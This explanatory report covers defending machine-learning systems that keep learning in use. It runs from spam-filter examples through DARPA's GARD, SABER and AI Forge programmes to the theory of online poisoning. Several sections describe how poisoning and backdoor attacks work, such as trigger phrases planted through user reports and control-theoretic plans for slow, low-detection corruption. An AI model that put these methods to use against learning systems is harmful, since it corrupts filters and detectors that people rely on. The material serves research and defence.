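# Machine learning that continues under attack: what DARPA has asked for and what research has found

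## Background: systems that learn in use, and those who attack them

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's answers fit the examples, and the developers then use the model on new cases. Many models stop changing at that point, but others keep learning in use because spam, malware and the sensor readings of an industrial plant change from year to year. The new data often come from outside the organisation that runs the model, and an attacker who supplies some of them can change the model itself. In June 2026 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) listed hardening such systems among the problems it wants researchers to solve.

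### Four ways to run a spam filter

Suppose a large mail service's spam filter is a neural network, a model in which a great many weights contribute to every decision. Users report spam that the filter missed and good mail that it wrongly caught, and each night the service updates the filter from that day's reports.

The service could have simply trained the filter once, on a large stock of labelled mail, and left it alone. Such a frozen model is easy to vouch for, since the filter that engineers tested in January is the same one that runs in December. But by then spammers have changed their wording, and the filter has not been updated. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe how advocates of machine learning in security, aware of this problem, wanted systems that respond to evolving inputs, both hostile and benign.

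Periodic retraining keeps the filter current. The engineers store every labelled message, add the new reports, and train a new filter on the whole archive every week or month. The archive still contains last year's spam, so the new filter learns to recognize that too. The service pays for the storage and for a full training run each time.

In online learning, the service skips the full run. It starts from its current weights and adjusts them after each new report or small batch of reports, and it does not need to keep the old mail. The nightly update in the example is online learning in this sense.

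Continual learning also requires the filter to keep what it learned before as it learns from a continuing stream of data or tasks. Researchers usually study this with a sequence of separate datasets, which for the filter might be lottery scams in spring, fake invoices in summer and bogus delivery notices in autumn. A single filter can be both online and continual, because "online" describes how the service makes each update and "continual" describes the result engineers want after many updates.

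### Why a model forgets, and two remedies

By summer nearly all the spam in the example consists of fake invoices, and each nightly update adjusts the weights to reduce the error on them. The batch contains no lottery scams, so the update doesn't account for errors on those and can change weights the filter needs to catch them. By autumn the filter may be letting them through again. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) attributes it to tasks sharing weights. Training on a new task overwrites capacity that an old task was using, which could not happen if each task had its own weights. The paper measures forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy a model ever reached on a task to its accuracy on that task at the end of training. A filter whose accuracy on lottery scams peaked at 98% and ended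 at 80% has a forgetting score of 18 percentage points.

Letting the weights move less would reduce forgetting but slow new learning. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. A very stable filter would still recognise the lottery scams but be slow to learn the invoices, while a very plastic one would learn the invoices in a night or two and forget the rest. Some designs avoid this conflict by reserving separate weights for each task, but that is awkward for a mail filter because there are no sharp boundaries between kinds of spam. Two other remedies work with shared weights.

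Replay mixes old examples into the new training. The service keeps a buffer of past messages, and every night it trains on the day's reports together with a sample from the buffer. If an update makes the filter much worse at catching lottery scams, that now shows up as an error during training. *LibContinual* (2025) describes replay as an approximation to training on all the data at once, and *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) calls it the most common approach. Replay requires memory and permission to keep the data, which is a serious matter when the data are other people's messages. *SPARS* (2026) gives memory and privacy as the main limits on its use. Some versions therefore generate artificial old examples instead of storing real ones. A finite buffer also protects only the kinds of message it contains.

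The second remedy stores no old mail. After the filter has learned the lottery scams, the engineers estimate how much its performance on them depends on each weight. During later training they add a penalty that grows as the important weights move away from their old values, while the unimportant ones stay free to change. A single coefficient, which the engineers choose by judgement, sets the balance between preserving old learning and acquiring new. As the filter learns more tasks, more of its weights are protected and it has less freedom to learn. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts this gradual loss of plasticity with the storage and computing that replay requires.

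Both remedies protect old knowledge, wherever it came from. If false reports entered the buffer in spring, replay keeps training the filter on them all summer.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A spammer can get past a filter by changing the message, which is called evasion, or by changing the filter itself. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recalls a spammer who added an invisible section full of reputable web domains to each email, so that Gmail's classifier took into account text the recipient never saw. This left the classifier's weights unchanged. Evasion works against both frozen models and models that keep learning, and much of the research on attacks concerns it.

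Poisoning alters the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for instance every week, on mail that included the attacker's.

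SpamBayes, which is much simpler than a neural network, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. When the two kinds of mail are equally common, the raw score is the share of messages containing the word that were spam. If "invoice" occurs in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 90 of 5,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.10. If 101 more spam messages arrive, all containing the word, the score rises to about 0.55. Nelson and colleagues' attack raised the scores of tens of thousands of ordinary words at once, until the filter mistook legitimate mail for spam. The attack required no mislabeling, because the messages really were spam. Adding 101 of them to a training set of 10,000 messages reduced accuracy so much that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on.

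The 1% figure is a share of messages, and it understates the attacker's share of the text because the attack messages were very long. In the most effective practical version of the attack, when 2% of the messages were the attacker's, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. A filter that capped the length of its training messages would have faced a much weaker attack.

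Poisoning can also target a single email. In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tried to make the filter block an expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained the words likely to appear in it. The damage from such an attack is hard to see. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning by watching a model's ordinary accuracy figures, but call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

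A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A spammer with many accounts on the mail service might rescue messages from the spam folder that all carry the same odd phrase in the footer, until the filter treats the phrase as proof of good mail. The filter still handles other mail normally, and the spammer can later add the phrase to spam to get it through. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017 on image classifiers, using a small patch in the corner of some training pictures, and others have since extended the method to text, audio and malware detection. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the behaviour and to the inputs to trigger it. A filter that learns from its users' mail provides both through the same channel.

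### What the attacker knows

Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and, in the strictest version, its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. They regard white-box attacks as a test of the worst case, so a defence that holds only against attackers with little knowledge is weak evidence of safety.

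The SpamBayes experiments suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the victim's email. An attacker who knew only that the victim wrote in English could use a dictionary. A list of words from real online discussions, which included slang and misspellings, did considerably more damage. In attacks aimed at one particular email, 300 attack messages sent to a 5,000-message inbox changed the filter's verdict on 60% of targets when the attacker had guessed just 30% of the target's words. The percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets, but partial knowledge of an email was clearly enough for the attack to work.

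An attacker can also learn about a system by querying it. In *Adversarial Online Learning*, Collins and Dasgupta (2020) of the US Naval Research Laboratory studied attackers who could send only a few test queries to a text classifier. Their gray-box method misled the classifier more effectively than a black-box attack and required fewer resources than a white-box one.

### Each update is another opportunity

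Someone who wants to poison a frozen filter has to get bad messages into the training data before the engineers use it. After that, the attacker can only try to evade the filter. The filter in the example takes in new training data every night, so the attacker can keep trying to poison it, and can check each result by sending a message to their own account and seeing where it lands. The attacker loses little from a failed attempt and learns something for the next one.

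Collins and Dasgupta, whose project ran on the laboratory's own funds from 2017 to 2020, therefore treated the contest as a repeated game. The attacker could probe the learner for blind spots or corrupt its training, and the learner could choose how to predict and what data to take in. Their main defence cut the cost of classification by 30 to 40% without a loss of accuracy. However, they tested it against evasion, using text that an adversary had altered to mislead the classifier, so the result provides little evidence about a learner whose training data are under attack.

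Attackers have tried to corrupt deployed systems through the data they learn from. Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers flagged huge quantities of spam as "not spam", which gave them control of the labels as well as the messages. Nelson and colleagues had assumed that their attacker could not control labels. Bursztein does not say how much the filter changed, so the episode is better evidence that attackers tried than that they succeeded. The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016, had a clearer effect, and the company withdrew the chatbot in less than 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues discuss these cases alongside the poisoning of a malware-classification service and observe that in each one the attackers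 acted after release and relied on further updates. They add that poisoning remains difficult in practice because the attacker must control part of the training.

Industrial plants have a similar weakness. Their operators often retrain attack detectors on readings from the running plant because normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to treat them as normal, so a later attack goes undetected.

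Repeated training can also help the defender. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to training, comparing each new model with the last on the same traffic, and refusing to launch a model that fails on a fixed set of known cases. Forgetting can also work against the attacker. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server, Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors fade unless the compromised devices keep taking part. Backdoors last longer when the attacker plants them in weights that the model rarely uses. A spammer who wants a lasting backdoor in the mail filter may therefore have to keep supplying poisoned data, which gives the service more chances to detect the attack.

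### How DARPA funds research

DARPA is a research and development agency within the US Department of War, called the Department of Defense in older documents. It was founded in 1958, shortly after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, and DARPA puts its 2026 budget at $4.322 billion. Programme managers, who typically serve less than five years, define the problems and milestones, and outside teams do much of the research. According to a DARPA page archived in 2016, programmes lasted three to five years on average, after which the agency moved its resources to other priorities. Researchers apply through published solicitations, most of which are for a particular programme, though DARPA offices also issue general calls for ideas that no current programme covers. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel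 Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) describes one programme of the usual kind, Lifelong Learning Machines, which began in 2017 and aimed to build systems that adapt without forgetting. AI Forge, the source of the 2026 challenge, funds university projects of up to one year.

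## What DARPA and other funders have asked researchers to solve

DARPA first funded the two halves of its 2026 challenge separately. Its 2017 programme, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), dealt with adapting without forgetting. Its evaluators measured how well a system retained old tasks, whether learning one task helped with others, how much experience the system needed, and how it compared with one trained for a single task. In 2019 a team at the University of Southern California reported that a robotic limb driven by artificial tendons had learned to push a treadmill, starting from five minutes of random movement. That result concerns learning quickly from little experience, and neither it nor the evaluators' measures involve an opponent trying to make the system learn the wrong thing.

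In 2019 DARPA launched a second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to deal with opponents who try to deceive machine-learning systems. Hava Siegelmann, who managed L2M, was also the technical contact for GARD, but the two programmes had separate goals and tests.

### GARD: defences for whole classes of attack

DARPA (2019) announced GARD with a much-cited example, in which a few visual changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Defences against such tricks existed, but each targeted particular attacks, and new attacks kept getting past them.

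DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, singles out adversarial training as the most promising defence. Engineers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, keeping each alteration within a fixed size limit. The model then resists any attack within that limit, whatever method the attacker used to find it. But the training is slow, and the protection depends on how the engineers measured size. For example, a model that tolerates a tiny change to every pixel of a picture may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on one corner.

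DARPA's three objectives were a theory of what makes a learning system defensible, defence algorithms that work against broad categories of attack, and an evaluation framework that uses realistic scenarios to show users which defence suits which situation. Teams in the programme could work on poisoning, attacks made after training, or both. DARPA also encouraged them to defend against backdoors.

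DARPA did not allow GARD teams to invent new attacks to advance their research. They had to rely on published ones, and the builders of the testbed would add others as they appeared in the literature. A weakness that nobody had written about would therefore not show up in the tests. DARPA also ruled out methods that only detect attacks, because it considered detection a useful part of a defence but not a full solution. It excluded attacks on military systems because GARD was basic research.

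To score a defence, DARPA compared four accuracy figures. N is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M the same with the new defence. Two ratios follow:

- Defence figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence wins back.
- Improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P), the new defence's gain divided by the existing defence's gain.

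Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 20%. An existing defence brings it back to 40%, and a new one brings it back to 70%. The new defence has recovered 50 of the 70 lost points, a figure of merit of 0.71, and its gain is 2.5 times that of the existing defence. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases, with targets that rose steeply from each phase to the next.

| Phase | Length | What the evaluations added | Targets for images (merit / improvement) | Targets for sound and video |
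|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Single sensors; poisoning or attacks after training | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors, backdoors, combined attacks | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together; active and adaptive defences | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

The defence in the example would only just pass the second phase for images. To pass the third, it would have to restore accuracy to more than 86.5%. The very high target of 100 for sound and video depends heavily on the defence used for comparison. A new defence can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so it can beat the old one a hundredfold only if the old one recovers less than 1%. DARPA noted in the same document that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems and no defences against them, so new work had a very weak baseline to improve on.

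Both ratios use accuracy measured at a single moment, which suits a model that stays the same after training. If an attacker made a mail filter slightly less accurate every week, the filter's score would depend on the week in which evaluators measured it.

### Did GARD test a system that learns in use?

The 2019 plans describe no scenario in which a model keeps learning while someone attacks it. DARPA's diagram of the problem puts the training data and learning algorithm in a "learning system", and the finished model and its output in a separate "runtime system". An attacker could interfere with either system, but the diagram shows no path for data the model receives in use to return to training.

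The "adaptive" defences of the third phase come closest to learning that continues under attack. DARPA wanted defences that could adjust to variations in an attack, and it expected later projects to let the defender choose what further data to collect, for instance by taking another look at a suspicious object. Because such a defence changes its behaviour in use, an attacker might try to mislead the adjustment, but the plans do not include a test of this.

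The plans left the detailed scenarios to a government evaluator, so they do not establish what the programme eventually ran. Some further evidence comes from the documentation of Armory, the testbed that GARD's researchers built. In one Armory scenario, an attacker alters speech recordings, though not in real time, to escape recognition or impersonate another speaker. In the poisoning scenarios, the attacker tampers with training images, and all of these scenarios target particular images. This harm differs from a slow, general decline in accuracy, which DARPA would put at the centre of its 2026 challenge.

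GARD's tools may outlast its other products. In December 2021 the programme released a collection of them in a public repository, with contributions from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021). Armory lets researchers test a defence repeatedly against known attacks under different conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and covers both poisoning and evasion. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study printed patches that fool object detectors.

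Google contributed a set of defences that are known to be broken. They represent common ideas, and researchers can practise finding the faults in them before evaluating their own work. Researchers needed this practice because designers often believed that a defence worked against a wide range of attacks when a small variation was enough to defeat it. Bruce Draper, who by then managed GARD, compared the open release to how cryptographers publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

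In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

### Closer to systems in use

Collins and Dasgupta's project at the Naval Research Laboratory had already set a learner against an attacker in a repeated game. GARD accepted that approach only where it served the programme's narrower problems. However, Collins and Dasgupta tested their main defence against evasion, so the laboratory had combined the two questions more in its theory than in its experiments.

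DARPA's next programme on attacks, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moved from datasets to machines. DARPA began it in 2025 after observing that nobody had demonstrated practical adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that the armed forces were using AI-enabled systems without knowing the risks. It proposed a standing red team, which would attack systems on their owner's behalf and keep adding new techniques and tools as they emerged.

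The test systems include an autonomous ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors at once. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about each system to find out how much that knowledge helps. In February 2026 the agency awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for work on the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SABER is meant to assess deployed systems, so it could reveal that a learning system is easy to corrupt, but others would have to fix how the system learns.

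Other US agencies have concentrated on the training data. NIST has helped intelligence community partners run a competition on detecting stealthy attacks against training data. NIST's *Spotlight* on the competition gives the example of an aircraft detector with a backdoor that makes it miss any plane parked beside a red X. In March 2026, the US Army asked industry for ways to protect deep-learning systems from poisoned data and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026).

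### The 2026 challenge

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report that sets out the programme's research agenda, finally combines the two questions in one challenge, "Hardening Continual Learning Systems". The report lists 15 challenges in three groups: making AI systems understandable to people, keeping them under their operators' control, and keeping them reliable under deliberate attack. This one belongs to the last group. DARPA drew up the list with guidance from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of it came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

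DARPA justifies public money for the whole list by arguing that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is only partly convincing for continual learning, since Google, for example, already has to defend a mail classifier that learns from its users' reports. The argument is stronger for military uses where conditions change within hours, the attacker is a state, and a mistake can kill people, because few commercial products face all three.

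The main question is how to secure the learning process against "both acute exploits and long-term model corruption". In the mail filter, an acute exploit might be a burst of false reports one evening that lets a scam through the next morning. Long-term corruption might be a handful of false reports every week for a year. A defence against one can miss the other. For example, limiting how much the filter can change in a single night reduces the effect of the burst, but not of the slow attack, because its nightly changes stay below the limit.

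DARPA defines continual learning as the ability to learn directly from continuous streams of data. This is broader than the meaning used so far, since it does not require the system to keep what it learned before. The nightly mail filter would qualify even if it had forgotten last spring's scams by autumn. Catastrophic forgetting, L2M's central concern, is therefore covered only indirectly, through DARPA's worry about performance that degrades over time. An attacker who made a system forget would degrade its performance, but a team could answer the challenge with a well-defended online learner and never measure forgetting.

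Periodic retraining is the obvious alternative to continual learning. DARPA accepts that it is possible but considers it often too slow when threats or conditions change quickly. The acceptable delay depends on the system. A mail service can wait until the weekend for an update, but a vehicle whose sensors meet a new kind of jamming cannot. DARPA also holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. It offers no evidence for this and no comparison with a frozen or regularly retrained model, so the claim is best read as a premise of the funding. A proposal that mainly argued for switching the learning off would fit the challenge poorly.

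DARPA describes an attacker who uses the data stream as a permanent way in, to wear down the model's performance or to plant backdoors. It doesn't specify what share of the stream the attacker supplies, whether the attacker can also choose the labels, or how much of the model the attacker can see, all of which an experimenter needs to know. For the neighbouring challenge on compromised training data, DARPA tells researchers to be explicit about such matters and warns that even a small, constant number of manipulated files can create a backdoor, however large the dataset. Teams working on continual learning will have to set their own attack budgets, and their results will be hard to compare unless they coordinate.

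The first of DARPA's three key research areas is methods to tell benign distribution shift from data that an attacker has injected. Suppose the mail filter suddenly receives more reports of bogus delivery notices. Criminals may have started a new campaign, and the filter should learn from the reports at once. Or someone may be flooding the service with spam that imitates a real courier's messages so that the filter starts blocking the courier. In both cases the word "parcel" becomes more common in spam. If the service treats every sudden change as an attack, it gives up the quick adaptation that DARPA wants, and if it accepts every plausible change, it lets the attacker train the filter. GARD would not have funded a project on detection alone. In the 2026 challenge, detection is one of several things that a secure learner needs.

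Online unlearning, the next area, would remove the effect of malicious inputs without retraining the whole system. Deleting the bad messages from the archive would not do this, because they have already changed the filter's weights and every later update started from those changed weights. The service could train a new filter on a clean archive, but DARPA wants to avoid that because it is slow. Unlearning also requires someone to identify the malicious inputs first, so its value depends on how well the system detects them.

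Each step of a slow poisoning attack looks harmless, so a detector has little to find and an unlearning procedure has nothing definite to remove. DARPA therefore also asks for "verifiable mechanisms" that prevent long-term degradation from persistent, "low-and-slow" poisoning. "Verifiable" could mean a mathematical proof that total damage stays below a stated bound. It could also mean a test or record that an outside inspector can check, which is a much weaker requirement. DARPA does not specify which it means, so two teams could claim to have met the requirement with very different kinds of evidence.

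DARPA's overall goal is a system that can adapt to new missions "without inheriting new vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this is a very high standard, because any system that learns from outside data can be attacked through that data in a way that a frozen model cannot. A more workable reading is that the added risk should be small and known. The continual-learning challenge gives no figure for acceptable risk and has no metric, dataset or threshold for success, whereas GARD's teams had numerical targets for every phase. The lack of targets partly reflects the state of the field, since DARPA asks researchers in another challenge in the same group to create common metrics and benchmarks for robustness under attack.

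Several other items on the list would help a learner under attack. One covers provenance, a verifiable record of where a system's data, code and components came from, along with tests that compare the behaviour of successive model versions. The mail service could use such a record to trace a bad update to the accounts behind it. Another item covers failures that emerge only after a long series of interactions, when the cause may lie far back. Investigators would need a history of those interactions to trace an attack that takes a year.

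### Money and conditions

DARPA opened the programme to universities on June 1, 2026 with a request for information, which gathers expressions of interest and does not lead to a contract. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes Project Ventures as risky, fast-moving university projects of up to one year. DARPA expected to pay $750,000 to $3 million or more for each and to make several awards a year. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its programme page. In his letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge explained that the responses would inform a call for short proposals, ending in a "Pitch Day" at which selected teams present their ideas.

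The first funding cycle had tighter terms than the range in the request. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, gives a total budget cap of $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. Applicants had to estimate their computing needs but leave hardware and cloud costs out of the main total. This fits the programme's design, in which AI companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models.

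Each university could submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with one group working on poisoned training data and another on continual learning had to choose between them or combine them in one project. Researchers could join another university's team without it counting toward their own university's limit. The lead researcher had to spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents could lead or co-lead, but other foreign nationals could take part with approval. National laboratories and non-academic federal agencies were not eligible, which would rule out the Naval Research Laboratory despite its earlier work.

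A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the call and negotiates the contracts, and a governing council selects the winners. After 12 months, the winners demonstrate their results to the council. They are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, a policy close to the one Draper defended for GARD. Attackers will be able to read the defences too, so a method that works only while it stays secret would be a poor candidate.

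The length of the awards matters more for continual learning than for most of the other challenges. GARD's teams had four years, but a Project Venture has only one, and the damage that DARPA fears may take longer than that to build up in a real system. Researchers can avoid the wait by feeding a model several years of stored data in a few days, but they would then also have to simulate an attacker who watches the system and changes tactics over those years.

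### What became of the challenge

DARPA said in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that it would revisit the programme's challenges every six months. The continual-learning challenge was still on the list on August 5, when Marge (2026) showed it among the "Cycle 1" challenges in a talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*. He summarised the problem in his slides: commercial AI takes in vast amounts of data and adapts continuously, while adversaries poison the data and attack at machine speed.

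No funded work had begun by August 2026, when GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active Project Ventures or published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* later listed the first cycle as closed. The platform's public pages name no winning team for any challenge, so there is no sign yet of whether a university chose continual learning or what it proposed.

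DARPA regrouped the agenda for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows nine headings in place of the original 15 challenges, and a fourth group, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence people need to keep trusting a system. None of the headings mentions continual learning, but two could cover parts of the old challenge. "Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries" would suit work on attackers who adjust to a system as it changes. "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption" would suit work on unlearning, because DARPA's question for that group includes how to restore secure operation after a successful attack.

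The new assurance group has a heading about maintaining the case for trusting a system over time, which could cover slow degradation from an attack or ordinary change. But because the problem is spread over three headings, a university that may answer only one of them has less reason to build the complete learner described in the June report, which detects an attack, removes its effects and limits any damage it missed. GovSignals gave October 23 as the date for the next AI Forge schedule.

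## What it means for a learner to withstand an attack

DARPA let each team choose its own measure of success. The choice matters because, under one standard measure in online-learning theory, a learner can score perfectly and still be wrong every time.

### The update rule and the attacker

At step t a model has weights θₜ. An example zₜ arrives, usually an input with a label, and an update rule U turns the old weights into new ones:

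θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, zₜ)

For most neural networks, U is a step of gradient descent. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on zₜ fastest, and a setting called the learning rate determines how far. The attacker cannot change θ directly but can alter some of the examples that U uses.

A detector in an industrial plant might store a single number, the normal temperature, and move it a tenth of the way toward each new reading. If the number is 50 degrees and an attacker sends a reading of 60, the number rises to 51. Ten genuine readings of 50 then remove about two thirds of the error. The learning rate, here one tenth, limits how quickly genuine readings can correct the number. An attacker who sends ten readings of 60 in a row raises it from 50 to about 56.5, and one who replaces every tenth reading with 60 indefinitely keeps it about one degree too high on average.

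Researchers express the attacker's goal as a quantity to raise or lower. For immediate error, it is the error of the next model, perhaps on a single scam due tomorrow morning. For forgetting, it is the error on an earlier task, such as catching lottery scams, while performance on current mail stays good. For a backdoor, it is the error on inputs that carry the trigger, measured against the verdict the attacker wants. For gradual movement to a chosen model, it is the distance between θₜ and a set of target weights. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) expresses the backdoor and chosen-model goals this way, and adds the cruder goal of pushing the weights away from a good model in any direction.

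Papers also define the attack budget differently. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) lets the attacker alter at most K examples in the stream. It also assumes that the learner forces every example into a fixed range, because one enormous example could otherwise move the weights almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues instead let the attacker alter every example but penalise larger alterations more. A defence that works against ten badly corrupted examples may fail against slight changes to every example, so results under the two budgets are not comparable.

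Attackers also differ in when they choose their inputs and what they know at that point. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, call an attacker oblivious if they decide in advance which corrupted inputs to send and when, and adaptive if they can respond to the learner's earlier outputs and the honest data so far. An attacker who plans in advance may still be well informed. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker plans only once, but does so after seeing the whole honest stream, including examples that have yet to reach the learner. Zhang and colleagues' attacker reacts to each update but does not know what will arrive next, which is closer to the position of a spammer with a test account.

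### Clean error and regret

The natural measure of success is clean error. If honest examples come from a distribution D, a model's clean error is the probability that it misjudges a fresh example from D, whatever data trained it. Wang and Chaudhuri use clean error as the attacker's objective. In their semi-online setting, only the final model's error counts, because nobody uses the earlier models. In the fully online setting, the objective adds up the errors of all the models along the way. The nightly mail filter belongs to the fully online setting, because recovering by June would not bring back an invoice it lost in March.

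A learner can have low clean error on today's mail and still be damaged. An engineer can detect forgetting only if D includes the old kinds of mail as well as the current ones. A backdoor may not show up in clean error, because honest messages seldom contain the trigger. Estimating clean error also requires some examples known to be honest.

Online-learning theory usually measures something else:

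regret = the learner's mistakes on the stream − the mistakes of the best fixed rule on the same stream

Theorists prove bounds on regret for "adversarial" data, meaning any sequence at all. A common method, Multiplicative Weights, keeps a score for each of N candidate rules, lowers the score of every rule that errs, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the scores. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) restates the standard guarantee. Over T rounds, the method's expected mistakes exceed those of the best rule by at most √((T/2) log N), even if an opponent chooses each example after watching the learner. With two rules and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 19 extra mistakes.

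This bound counts mistakes against the labels the learner received, so it does not guarantee protection against poisoning. Suppose the true label is always 1, and an attacker flips 600 of 1,000 labels to 0. A learner that always predicts 0 disagrees with only the 400 unflipped labels. No constant guess does better, so its regret is zero, yet it is wrong about all 1,000 true labels. A learner that always predicts 1 gets every true label right but disagrees with 600 received labels, so its regret is 200. Multiplicative Weights allows a regret of at most 19 here, which rules out always predicting the correct label.

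A learner that sees 600 zeros and 400 ones cannot tell whether the true label is always 1 and the attacker flipped 600 labels, or it is always 0 and the attacker flipped 400, and better mathematics would not help. The learner can achieve low clean error only under a further assumption, such as a smaller attack budget, a few trusted labels, or labels the attacker cannot touch. Limiting the attacker to a small share of the whole stream may still not be enough, because an attacker who mislabels all ten messages from one sender corrupts only 1% of a 1,000-message stream but everything the filter could learn about that sender.

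Regret is still the right measure for some problems. The gains and losses from forecasting share prices depend on the actual prices, even if a manipulator moved them. But the mail service cares whether a message really is spam, so it needs a bound on clean error.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Because each update starts from the last, an attacker who wants the most damage for the least effort has to plan a sequence of alterations. Zhang and colleagues treat this as optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer vehicles and run chemical plants. The state of the system is the current weights together with the honest example that has just arrived. The attacker's action is the example they pass on in its place. Each step has a cost:

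cost = λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

The attacker tries to minimize the total penalty over time, with later steps counting slightly less. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the penalty for altering data.

This attacker doesn't know the distribution of future examples, so they estimate it from those they have seen. At each step they simulate a possible future, plan several alterations, carry out only the first, and then plan again. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker's disadvantage from using an estimate is at most proportional to the estimate's error. For data drawn from a finite set, that error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples observed. An attacker can therefore plan better by watching the stream before acting.

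In the simplest experiment, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters. Its estimates of the cluster centres began at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3, but the honest data centred on −1 and +1 and so pulled them the other way. Over 500 steps, the attacker's loss was 3,643 if it did nothing. A greedy attacker, which minimised the loss at each step separately, reduced this only to 3,372. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 of a hypothetical attacker that saw the whole data stream beforehand.

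The planner succeeded by making large alterations early, which moved the estimates to the target, and then small ones to hold them there. The same pattern appeared when the researchers attacked linear classifiers and clustering methods on real datasets. In several of these tests, the large early alterations had pushed the planner's running cost above the cost of not attacking by about the fiftieth step, and it then fell much faster. A defender might hope to catch such an attacker during the early alterations, but an attacker who fears detection more would penalise large alterations more heavily and have reason to spread them out, which leads toward slow poisoning. The US National Science Foundation, an Air Force centre of excellence and the University of Wisconsin supported this research, and its acknowledgements do not mention DARPA.

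Wang and Chaudhuri had earlier studied where in a stream a limited number of altered examples does the most harm. They attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, including spam and handwritten digits. Without an attack, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. The best attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than flipping labels or an attack designed for a fixed training set.

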